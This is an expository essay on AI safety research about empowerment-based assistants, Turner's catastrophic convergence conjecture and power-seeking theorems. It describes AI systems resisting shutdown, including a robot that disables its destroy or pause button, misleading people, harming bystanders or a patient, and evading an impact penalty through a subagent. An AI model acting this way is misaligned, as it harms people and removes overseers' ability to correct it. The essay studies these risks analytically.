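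In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often, although it made 38 percent fewer of them. Assistants trained this way also raised a simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 percent over a baseline. This is promising evidence that an AI can help people without guessing their goals. But the study was small, and the assistant could only affect code that its user was writing, so it had no way to harm anyone else.

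Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. In their simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a grid of 25 squares, and boxes can block people's way. The assistant learns to help only the user. Yang and colleagues define the disempowerment of the bystander as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's total discounted empowerment over an episode, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that of an assistant acting at random. The bystander is worse off if $D_B$ is positive. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

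| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made little difference to the weaker assistants but an enormous difference to the strongest. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowerment maximizer already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to freeze the bystander.

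They also prove that the bystander must lose overall if the assistant more often chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, and the added damage exceeds what its other actions can repair. This is little more than bookkeeping, but it explains how the same layout can be harmless with one assistant and harmful with another. The opportunity to harm the bystander may always be there, but the harm depends on how often the assistant takes it.

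In one layout, the harm came from inaction. The bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline. An assistant acting at random will sometimes free the bystander, so one that never does looks harmful by comparison. Non-obstruction instead uses having no assistant as the baseline, and by that standard the bystander has lost nothing.

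Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, weighted equally, though other weights were possible. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward.

### Counting the goals people can attain

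Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have tried to work out how a robot should weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by roughly how many goals they can attain. For each possible goal $g$, the robot estimates the probability $C_h^g$ that person $h$ would achieve it if they tried. The estimate allows for the person's habits and mistakes, and for what they expect others to do. In the notation of their later paper, the person's power in bits is then

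$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \left(C_h^{g}\right)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham set $\zeta$ to 2, which rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives someone $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, gives $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. Their measure resembles Turner's idea of power as AU averaged over many goals, but with a fallible human instead of a perfect planner. It also depends on which goals are listed, and they warn that a convenient choice of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

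Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of the metric from axioms and predict how a robot that tries to increase it would behave. The robot would limit how many options it gives people, unlike one that maximizes empowerment, because with too many options they would make too many mistakes. The best number of options is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses what they want. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is 19 options, and the person would pick the right one about 53 percent of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they would pick the right one only 17 percent of the time, and their power would fall to 1.5 bits.

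The robot would also check orders that might be mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate that it should ask for confirmation once if the person errs 10 percent of the time and is slightly impatient. By their formula, asking once raises the discounted chance that the person gets what they wanted from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time would lower it slightly.

To combine the power of different people, they use

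$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

A higher $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. The 2025 paper sets $\xi = 1$ so that the robot won't take away anyone's last choice for another person's benefit. If two people have one bit of power each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Taking away one person's bit raises that person's term to 1, and the other person's term is always above zero, so no gain for the other person can make up for the loss.

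This protection already fails with three people. The sum starts at 1.5, and the robot can lower it by taking one person's only bit and giving the other two more than two bits each. The 2026 paper states that, in general, the protection holds against gains by up to $2^{\xi}-1$ other people. If everyone had one bit, protecting each person against the combined gains of eight billion others would require a $\xi$ of about 33.

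There is little experimental evidence so far. In the 2025 paper, a robot learned to increase the power of a simulated human stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without information about which square the human wanted to reach.

Heitzig and Potham also found incentives that people may not like. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. If people rely on it heavily enough, it may disable the pause button too. This is quite different from what Turner wanted from corrigibility, and it happens because the metric counts the robot's help as part of people's own power. They suggest, as one remedy, making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random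 or even against people, which would give it a reason to make them less dependent on it.

The robot might also mislead people about how others will behave, if the truth would lead them to coordinate badly. But changing what people want doesn't affect their score, because the metric measures how likely a person would be to achieve each goal if they had it. In the pancake example, the persuasive AI could score as well as the one that lets people choose for themselves, provided that the persuasion counts as a change of goal. A robot that maximized this metric would have no reason to manipulate people's goals for its own sake, but the metric wouldn't discourage such manipulation either.

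## What the conjecture says and what would refute it

The simulated assistants that froze a bystander had no goal of harming anyone. Turner's conjecture is about why a capable AI might harm people on a far larger scale: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." People can easily disagree about this sentence because they interpret "unaligned", "tend to" or "because of" differently.

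### Unaligned goals

The goals in question are reward functions. TurnTrout calls a reward function aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it stays optimal as the discount factor $\gamma$ rises toward 1, meaning that the agent cares more and more about the future.

Suppose an AI can sell its workshop, which gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, or build a factory, which gives nothing now and 0.2 at every later step. Selling is worth 1 and building is worth $0.2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, building is worth only 0.2, so the AI should sell. Building is better for every $\gamma$ above about 0.83, so only building is Blackwell-optimal. If the factory would ruin people, the goal is unaligned, even though a short-sighted agent with the same goal would do no harm.

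The word "all" makes this a strict standard, because a goal is unaligned if even one of its optimal policies is catastrophic. A reward function that gives 0 in every situation is unaligned, since every policy is optimal for it, including policies that kill everyone. An agent with this goal has no incentive to kill anyone, or to do anything else. If the conjecture is read literally, this goal is an exception to it, because some of the goal's optimal policies are catastrophic for reasons unrelated to power.

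If a world has finitely many states and actions, and we choose a reward function at random, there is some chance, though it may be tiny, that a policy people want will be optimal for it. Turner had written in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that an agent's utility function almost never matches ours, but later disagreed with that as a technical claim. Turner also suspects that some large families of goals contain no aligned member, such as reward functions that just add up weighted pixel values from a webcam.

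### From outer alignment to impact alignment

The conjecture is about the best policy for a goal, and a real AI may not follow that policy. Turner means it to cover agents that optimize a reward function in the real world, or in some other sufficiently complex environment with several agents, so a tic-tac-toe program that plays optimally without threatening anyone is not a counterexample.

Turner relied on the same restriction when discussing the experiments based on the Game of Life with Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher. Krakovna imagined caring only about the green patterns in one of these worlds. If the AI destroys them all and nobody can make more, she can no longer get what she wants, although the AI hasn't sought power. Turner replied that the conjecture isn't relevant there because the AI has no other agents to gain power over. That reply fits the stated scope, but it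 also means that experiments in single-agent worlds can't do much to confirm or refute the conjecture.

Turner's first version of the conjecture was about failures of outer alignment, which is whether the objective that designers train an AI on is a good one. Inner alignment is whether the AI ends up pursuing that objective. Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) distinguishes both from impact alignment. An agent is impact aligned if it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

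Suppose two AIs take over the world to make paperclips. The first AI's designers rewarded it for making paperclips. The second AI's designers chose a good objective, but the AI learned the wrong goal from its training. Only the first case is a failure of outer alignment, yet people lose just as much in both. Turner decided the original wording was a mistake, because what matters is how the AI's policy affects us, and changed the conjecture to refer to impact alignment.

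Good intentions aren't enough for impact alignment. Hubinger calls an agent intent aligned if the best policy for the goal its behavior reveals would be impact aligned. To be impact aligned itself, the agent must also pursue that goal competently in unfamiliar conditions. A reviewer of Hubinger's post gave the example of an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and couldn't see in what sense this researcher lacked the required competence. Whether or not the researcher lacked it, they weren't impact aligned, because the result is catastrophic.

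For the final wording, Turner adapted the definition of an aligned reward function from Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, replacing "trying to do what we want" with actually doing it. The conjecture now covers misalignment from any source, but still describes it in terms of optimal policies for a reward function. If training produces an AI that doesn't consistently pursue any goal, the conjecture doesn't directly apply to it.

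### Earlier versions of the idea

Turner quotes two earlier statements of a similar idea. In the essay *Scalable AI control*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that catastrophes mostly happen because our AI systems fail to effectively pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring money, on our behalf. Christiano also used these subgoals to compare AIs with different values. For example, we can compare how much money two AIs raise, even if it is hard to say whether one is better at making art than the other is at making paperclips.

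Jessica Taylor developed this idea in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* (2016). If an AI pursues such subgoals well for someone, that person gains power. Taylor argued that humans' share of the resources in space will roughly match their share of power when space colonization begins, so if they have 70 percent of the power, they should end up with about 70 percent of the reachable resources. Taylor therefore expected that keeping the long-term balance of power in humans' favor would be most of the alignment problem.

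Christiano and Taylor worry that AIs will fail to gain power for us, while Turner worries that AIs will gain it for themselves. These could be the same event, but they suggest different remedies. Taylor proposed estimating what kinds of power an unaligned AI would try to acquire, then designing an aligned AI to acquire those kinds of power for its user. Turner hoped to build an AI that doesn't try to gain much power for anyone.

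Taylor's argument also assumes that nothing damages the world so badly that neither humans nor AIs can ever colonize space, as a severe nuclear winter might. If that happened, the balance of power would no longer be a good guide to what people had lost, because everyone would have lost nearly everything.

### The two sub-claims

According to TurnTrout, the conjecture follows from two claims:

1. If people still have control over the future, humanity's long-term attainable utility (AU) is still reasonably high.
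2. Realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only in order to gain power for their own goals.

The first claim implies that an AI can cause a catastrophe only if people lose control, and the second that it has reason to take control only if it wants power.

Whether the first claim is true depends on what "control" means. If it only means that nobody else rules people, the survivors of an asteroid strike are a counterexample. If it means the ability to steer the future somewhere good, the survivors have lost it, and the claim is true almost by definition. Turner probably means something like the second, since the argument that human ability is sturdy assumed that people keep their power.

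This makes the second claim more important. Turner is fairly sure of it, and a later comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure* says more simply that, unless we assume an evil utility function, an agent seems to have a reason to hurt us only if doing so makes it more able to achieve its own goals. Turner also thinks this may explain why an AI with a slightly wrong goal might work against people, who have things it needs, instead of just serving them less well.

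But people can lose the ability to steer the future without anyone else gaining it, for instance in a nuclear war that leaves nobody able to do much. The two claims therefore don't quite imply the conjecture. We also need to assume that AIs rarely have reason to *destroy* people's ability to steer the future without acquiring it themselves, and I expect critics to attack this assumption.

Turner also assumes, for simplicity, that a single capable AI is affecting the world, and sets aside the harm that might result from many people deploying such systems.

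### The admitted exceptions

Turner never claimed that every unaligned goal leads to catastrophe, or that every catastrophe comes from power-seeking. For example, a goal best served by inaction is unaligned, because an AI pursuing it wouldn't do what people want, but the goal is harmless. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to switch itself off, not to stay off, will probably just switch itself off, however intelligent it is.

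Even inaction is safe only if nobody depends on the AI. A commenter called Pattern pointed out that giving this kind of goal to a system that protects the Earth from asteroids could be catastrophic. The AI's optimal policy would be to let the asteroid hit, even if one could blame whoever replaced the goal.

A second exception is a goal of harming people for its own sake. An AI with this goal would probably seek power too, since power would help it do more harm. But even without an interest in gaining power, it would do whatever harm it could from its current position. Turner distinguishes catastrophes that a goal rewards directly from those it rewards only indirectly, through power.

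The third exception is accidents, such as an AI mismanaging a power grid and triggering a nuclear war. Turner doesn't count this against the conjecture, which is about what makes catastrophic policies *optimal*. If the AI was trying to keep the grid running and blundered, its policy wasn't optimal.

But an AI can also cause unintended harm by following the best policy for its goal. Suppose its reward depends only on the cost of electricity, and preventing dangerous failures is expensive. The best policy may then include neglecting safety. If that leads to a war, the AI needn't have gained any power. Cases like this do count against the conjecture.

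A single counterexample wouldn't refute the conjecture, because it is only about what unaligned goals "tend to" lead to. Turner explains the phrase by saying that power-seeking is realistically why we worry about catastrophe, which doesn't tell us how to count goals. We could choose reward functions at random or consider only the goals that companies are likely to give their AIs, and the proportion that lead to catastrophe might be very different. The theorems about power-seeking mostly concern randomly chosen reward functions, but a practical forecast needs to consider the goals companies are likely to choose.

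### Two readings

Turner has also stated the conjecture as a conditional: if a goal isn't evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, the reason is power-seeking. Joe Collman, a commenter on the original post, agreed that Turner meant this but noted that the official wording differs. Collman compared it to the sentence "People teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen." That sentence is true, but it doesn't imply that they would survive if they had oxygen.

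I call Turner's conditional the weak reading because it doesn't imply anything about how many unaligned goals are dangerous. The strong reading, which is closer to the official wording, is that most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe through power-seeking.

Neither reading comes with a threshold, so the two made-up cases in the table use assumed ones. For the strong reading, more than half of all unaligned goals must lead to catastrophe through power-seeking. For the weak reading, at least three quarters of the unaligned goals that lead to catastrophe must do so through power-seeking.

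| Out of 100 unaligned goals | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic through power-seeking | 4 | 55 |
| Catastrophic in some other way | 1 | 35 |
| Not catastrophic | 95 | 10 |
| Share of catastrophic goals explained by power-seeking | 80% | 61% |
| Weak reading | Holds | Fails |
| Strong reading | Fails | Holds |

In case A, unaligned goals are usually harmless, but most of the danger they do pose comes from power-seeking. In case B, unaligned goals are extremely dangerous, often for reasons unrelated to power. Case B is possible only because the weak reading requires more than a bare majority. If half were enough, the strong reading would imply the weak one.

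Showing that most unaligned goals have harmless optimal policies would refute the strong reading but not the weak one. Refuting the weak reading would require showing that a large share of catastrophic policies are optimal for some reason other than power.

If designers could remove every incentive to gain power, at least 1 catastrophic goal would remain in case A and at least 35 in case B. Collman's example suggests the true numbers could be higher. A person on the moon with plenty of oxygen would still be in a vacuum. Similarly, if an AI no longer had reason to gain power, a different catastrophic policy might become the best one available to it.

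We also need a way to recognize power-seeking that doesn't depend on the outcome. Otherwise one could say that any catastrophic policy must have increased the AI's power, since it was the best way to achieve the AI's goal, and nothing could refute the conjecture. AU is the value of the best available plan, so an AI that has always known how to take over the world already has a high AU for its own goal before it does so. Checking whether that AU goes up is therefore not enough.

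Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of Turner's 2020 post *Can we get impact measurement right?* In a deterministic world, a perfectly optimal agent is never surprised, so its beliefs about what it can achieve never change. Turner replied that power in the intuitive sense concerns opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. By that standard, an AI that acquires a fortune gains power even if it foresaw every step. Averaging AU over many goals is a more precise standard, because it doesn't assume that the AI is already following the best plan for each.

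### Attainable utility preservation

The weak reading is useful because it implies that an AI with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. One reader objected that "if A, then B" doesn't entail "if not A, then not B". Turner answered that the inference runs from catastrophe to power-seeking, so the conclusion follows if catastrophic policies are optimal only because of power-seeking.

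In its ideal form, attainable utility preservation would remove that incentive by penalizing an agent for gaining power. A paperclip maker might improve its production slightly, but it wouldn't copy itself or build a lot of factories. One practical version gives the agent this reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\left|Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{Q^*_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)}$$

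Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $Q^*_{\text{aux}}$ is the agent's AU for some auxiliary goal after an action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Designers can start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

Turner worried that a clever agent could become far better at its task without changing its AU for the auxiliary goal. Using the task itself as the auxiliary goal seemed to fix this, but a reader called Ofer pointed out a different loophole. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, explained it in more detail. The agent could build a subagent that pursues the task freely and restrains the original agent. The original agent's AU would then be about the same whether it acted or not, so the penalty would disappear while the subagent gained power. Turner basically agreed, but doubted that the problem was insurmountable.

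### The health assistant

The subagent objection is that the formula may fail to remove the incentive to gain power, so it doesn't challenge the conjecture itself. Another reader asked whether an AI might do something terrible even without that incentive. Suppose an assistant is supposed to keep someone healthy, but its objective is maximized when the patient is dead, since dead people can't get sick. Killing the patient wouldn't increase the assistant's power and would probably lead people to shut the assistant off. The reader added that the same could happen with any objective an AI can achieve by destroying things.

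Turner agreed that the AI might do this, but said it wasn't a catastrophe in the relevant sense because it didn't threaten humanity. That is a reasonable reply if the conjecture is about humanity as a whole. But the patient has suffered a catastrophe by Turner's definition, since death destroys their ability to get what they want. The weak reading is therefore much less plausible if it is meant to cover catastrophes for individuals.

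The example is also easy to change so that it does threaten humanity. Suppose an AI's goal is to minimize the number of sick people in the world. The AI doesn't value harm for its own sake, but human extinction would directly achieve its goal by reducing that number to zero.

An AI whose reason for killing everyone isn't to gain power might still need a great deal of power to do it. If it first had to acquire money, laboratories and influence, a penalty on gaining power could stop it. But if it already had access to a sufficiently dangerous virus, it might not need any more power. The conjecture's usefulness therefore depends on how much harm an AI can do from its starting position.

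Turner also said in the same discussion that if an agent already has a lot of power and this isn't catastrophic for us, its continued existence doesn't make things much worse, because the harm comes from a change in who has power. That seems right for an agent that has long held power without hurting anyone. It's less reassuring if people have only just given an AI control of a laboratory, since they don't yet know what its goal will lead it to do there.

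### How likely the conjecture is to be true

At the end of the series, in 2020, Turner was 70 percent confident that the conjecture is true and 85 percent confident that, if it is, the ideal form of attainable utility preservation prevents catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about a 60 percent chance that the conjecture is true and the ideal method works, leaving aside whether anyone can build it.

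Turner was also 75 percent confident, more than for the conjecture, that agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning algorithms on arbitrary reward signals generally try to take over the world. This claim is closer to the strong reading, but it concerns trained agents instead of optimal policies. Turner later criticized treating reward as an AI's goal, so I doubt that the 2020 figures, especially this one, are a good guide to Turner's current views.

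Shah liked the conjecture very much, but called the argument for it intuitive and "certainly not ironclad". Shah thought researchers should mainly try to prevent AIs from causing catastrophes "intentionally", without trying to guarantee that accidents never happen, and thought the conjecture expressed this clearly. Shah also thought that if we could avoid convergent instrumental subgoals, we would probably have solved AI safety.

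Even Turner wasn't very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. *Can we get impact measurement right?* mentions the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, and the danger that the first developer to weaken the penalty too much or abandon it "ends the game". Turner cared more about understanding the problem, and thought it would also be interesting to learn that the conjecture was false, because existing accounts of how alignment fails didn't predict it.

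Krakovna wasn't convinced by the conjecture, and noted in the discussion of the series' conclusion that people already worry about pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, none of which requires anyone to take over the world. Krakovna argued that the world is fragile enough for a superintelligent AI to trigger one of these disasters relatively easily. Turner acknowledged these contrary intuitions in a note to the 70 percent figure.

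Krakovna gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, killing most or all life on Earth. If the pandemic doesn't make the AI better at earning reward, a penalty on increases in its AU won't discourage it from letting the virus out. The same penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, which seems backwards.

A defender of the conjecture could call the escape an accident, and so already an exception, but whether that's right depends on why the AI was careless. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each virus and can design 10 a month with proper safety checks or 11 without them. If a pandemic wouldn't affect its work, skipping the checks is optimal, and the carelessness comes directly from the goal.

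The answer changes if the AI needs people to keep the laboratory running. Suppose skipping the checks creates a 1 percent chance each month of a pandemic that permanently shuts the laboratory. The careless AI can expect to work for 100 months and design 1,100 viruses. The careful one designs that many in 110 months and then continues, so a sufficiently far-sighted AI will do the checks.

An AI that depends on people has some reason to keep them alive, whatever its goal, and loses that reason once it can manage without them. If it must first acquire its own power supply, machines and security, power-seeking is still an important part of the explanation for the catastrophe, as Turner would expect. If people give it a fully automated laboratory at the start, the best policy for its goal can be catastrophic without any power-seeking.

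## Why most goals might reward gaining power

An AI that starts out in charge of a fully automated laboratory may not need more power, but most agents start with far less. If more control over the world would help them achieve nearly any goal, that would give some support to the strong reading of the conjecture.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a highly capable AI would try to survive, improve itself, acquire resources and protect its goals from change, almost regardless of what those goals were. In 2012, Bostrom described instrumental convergence as the idea that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain means because these would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) quotes his example of a machine that only wants to calculate the digits of π. Even this machine would often have reason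 to acquire unlimited physical resources, and Bostrom points out that human beings are physical resources.

Skeptics suspected that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). In the version published in 2021, they proved that in many environments most reward functions favor keeping options open. This tendency comes from the structure of the environment and doesn't require the agent to have anything like an instinct.

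### Power as average attainable utility

Attainable utility (AU) is about one goal at a time. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ by averaging AU over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, with two adjustments:

$$\mathrm{Power}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step. For example, an agent that will receive 0.6 at every future step has a discounted total of $0.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction gives 0.6 again, whatever $\gamma$ is.

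Suppose we draw the reward of each state separately and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one final state, meaning a state it can never leave, gets whatever reward that state happens to have, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can go straight to either of two final states will choose the better one, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. With $n$ final states, the chance that every reward is below $x$ is $x^n$, so the average of the best one is

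$$\int_0^1 x\cdot n x^{n-1}\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Three final states therefore give a power of 3/4, and ten give about 0.91. Each additional option adds less power than the previous one. The second adds 1/6, the third 1/12 and the hundredth about 1/10,000. By this measure, an agent with many options gains very little on average from having more, although a particular goal might depend entirely on the hundredth option.

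A state also adds less to an agent's power if the agent can't stay there. Suppose an agent can either remain in state A or alternate between A and B, but can't remain in B. If it is very far-sighted, its power in state A is 7/12, which is more than the 1/2 it would have with A alone but less than the 2/3 it would have if it could stay in either. Empowerment, a measure based on how much actions influence later states, can't always make such comparisons, because someone must choose how many steps to look ahead. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, its value changes depending on whether that number is odd or even.

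Like AU, this formula assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so Turner and colleagues also define power using the policy an agent would actually follow for each goal. Their example has five final states, two of which are each reached by a single action hidden among $10^{10^{10}}$ others. With uniform rewards and a far-sighted agent, acting at random gives a power of 1/2. Learning to reach the three easy states raises it to 3/4, and learning to reach all five raises it to 5/6. The agent gains power just by learning, since nothing else in the world changes.

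All these figures depend on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If the only goal in it were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the greatest possible power. Showing that staying on is better for most goals requires an argument that doesn't depend on a convenient choice of distribution.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose a far-sighted agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. The four final states have rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 0, in some order. The agent's best policy is to go to the state worth 9, since it will spend nearly all its time there. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, that state is one the agent can reach only by staying on, so three quarters of the assignments favor staying on. The same is true for any four distinct rewards.

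The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, then exchanging the shutdown state's reward with that of one particular state the agent can reach by staying on makes staying on the best choice. Two different assignments are still different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favor staying on as favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that this works whenever the larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabeling states can turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads immediately to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghost, including many that have nothing to do with the usual score.

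In the 2021 theorem, "most" means only that at least as many permutations favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. The three-quarters figure comes from counting the cases in this example.

The best policy for most goals doesn't always lead to greater power. Turner and colleagues found an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for twice as many goals. Their example works like a choice between two roads. The north road leads to a town where you can stay or continue to a junction with roads to two other towns. The east road goes straight to the junction. Going north keeps all three towns available, but it's a detour unless you want to stay in the northern one.

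An agent also doesn't keep its options forever. After staying on, the agent in the shutdown example settles in one of the three final states, where its power is 1/2, the same as if it had shut down. The theorem explains why an agent would keep its options open until it can use them, which is different from accumulating more and more power.

The theorem concerns only the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues point out that most goals favor walking through a room without immediately smashing the vase, because smashing it rules out futures with an intact vase. An agent that avoids irreversible changes seems fairly safe, but the theorem doesn't show that it would preserve other people's options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking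 power disempowers others. The catastrophic convergence conjecture needs this link between seeking power and disempowering others, because people suffer a catastrophe only if their own AU collapses.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, where the agent can see everything relevant. Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies, and they see only part of the world. The required symmetry can also fail. If chance affects different parts of an environment in irregular ways, there may be no relabeling that turns one set of outcomes into part of another.

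Far-sightedness matters too. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the shutdown state with the state that immediately follows staying on. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so only half of the assignments favor staying on. The share rises toward three quarters as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that covers every value of $\gamma$, but it requires the agent's entire paths to match, not just where they end.

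Finally, the count gives every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues recognize that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some permutations are much more likely than others. They add that it may still be hard to find a function that doesn't reward dangerous kinds of power-seeking, which may be true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Agents that are imperfect or trained

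Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can switch its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has $n$ rearrangements that lead to the larger set, and no rearrangement is counted twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. The 2021 theorem lacked this guarantee. In the shutdown example, $n$ is 3, which again gives three quarters.

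They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man in which the player either dies immediately or goes on to eat a cherry or an apple:

| How the player decides | Settings that lead to death | Settings that lead to fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the outcome with the highest utility, where the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if it is 1 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
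| Always runs into the ghost | All | None |

The player in the second row isn't pursuing any goal, but the counting argument works just as well for it. The player in the last row isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The prediction also depends on whether settings assign rewards to final outcomes or to actions. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down a ladder avoids death. If settings assign rewards to final outcomes, most of them favor climbing down, because a living player can reach more outcomes. If they assign rewards to actions, the same theorem implies that four fifths of them favor a fatal action. Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over actions less worrying, and also less useful in practice, since people usually want to direct an AI toward results.

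Turner and Tadepalli connect retargetability with capability. DQN, an early algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with a neural network, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room of the game, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't affect what it learns. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword as well as the key in the first room, so making the sword more valuable than the key will get it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the training methods people find most impressive will also tend to be the most retargetable. In 2022 they wrote that existing agents were harmless because those agents couldn't learn the complicated plans needed to resist shutdown.

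In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine what happens once training has ruled out some goals. They consider every goal for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior fitted both "get the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

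Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, with no way back to any state it visited in training. Training hasn't constrained the rewards of the states ahead, so permuting those rewards gives goals that are still compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown, where $n$ is the number of states the agent can revisit often enough. In their model, shutdown gives its reward only once. If shutdown is worth 5 and a state the agent can revisit is worth 2, swapping the rewards makes that state worth 5 on each visit, which is better than the single reward of 2 from shutdown.

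This brings the theory closer to real AI systems, but it relies on strong assumptions. One is that no reward is negative. If staying on brought a negative reward at every step, many more goals would favor shutting down. Another is that the learned goal is chosen at random from the compatible ones, so training teaches the agent nothing about situations it hasn't encountered. An agent that has learned to accept shutdown in a thousand offices would be no more likely to accept it in an unfamiliar one. Some lessons surely carry over better than that, although the CoinRun agent shows that they can carry over in the wrong way.

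### Rewards and goals

Krakovna and Kramar distinguish between the reward an agent receives in training and the goal it learns. Turner's early work often didn't make this distinction, but Turner corrected this in 2022 with the slogan "reward is not the optimization target."

Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it, which probably concerned trash and cans. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but its training hasn't given it any reason to care. It may even have a reason to avoid pressing the button itself, since this could turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor. Turner also compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but didn't produce people who want above all to have as many as possible.

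Turner was mainly discussing methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without a separate procedure for planning ahead. Even with these methods, a network might learn its own planning procedure that aims at reward. Turner also conceded in 2025 that language models learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models aim at reward.

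The theorems still hold as mathematics, so most permutations of a reward function still favor the larger set of outcomes. But the fact that most reward functions favor power doesn't imply that most trained systems will seek it. Training a system on a randomly chosen reward function doesn't give it a randomly chosen goal, and may not give it a far-sighted goal at all. Turner and Tadepalli mention the warning in a footnote, but it applies less to their theorem, which requires only that rearranging the rewards changes what the trained system does, whether or not the system's goal is to get reward.

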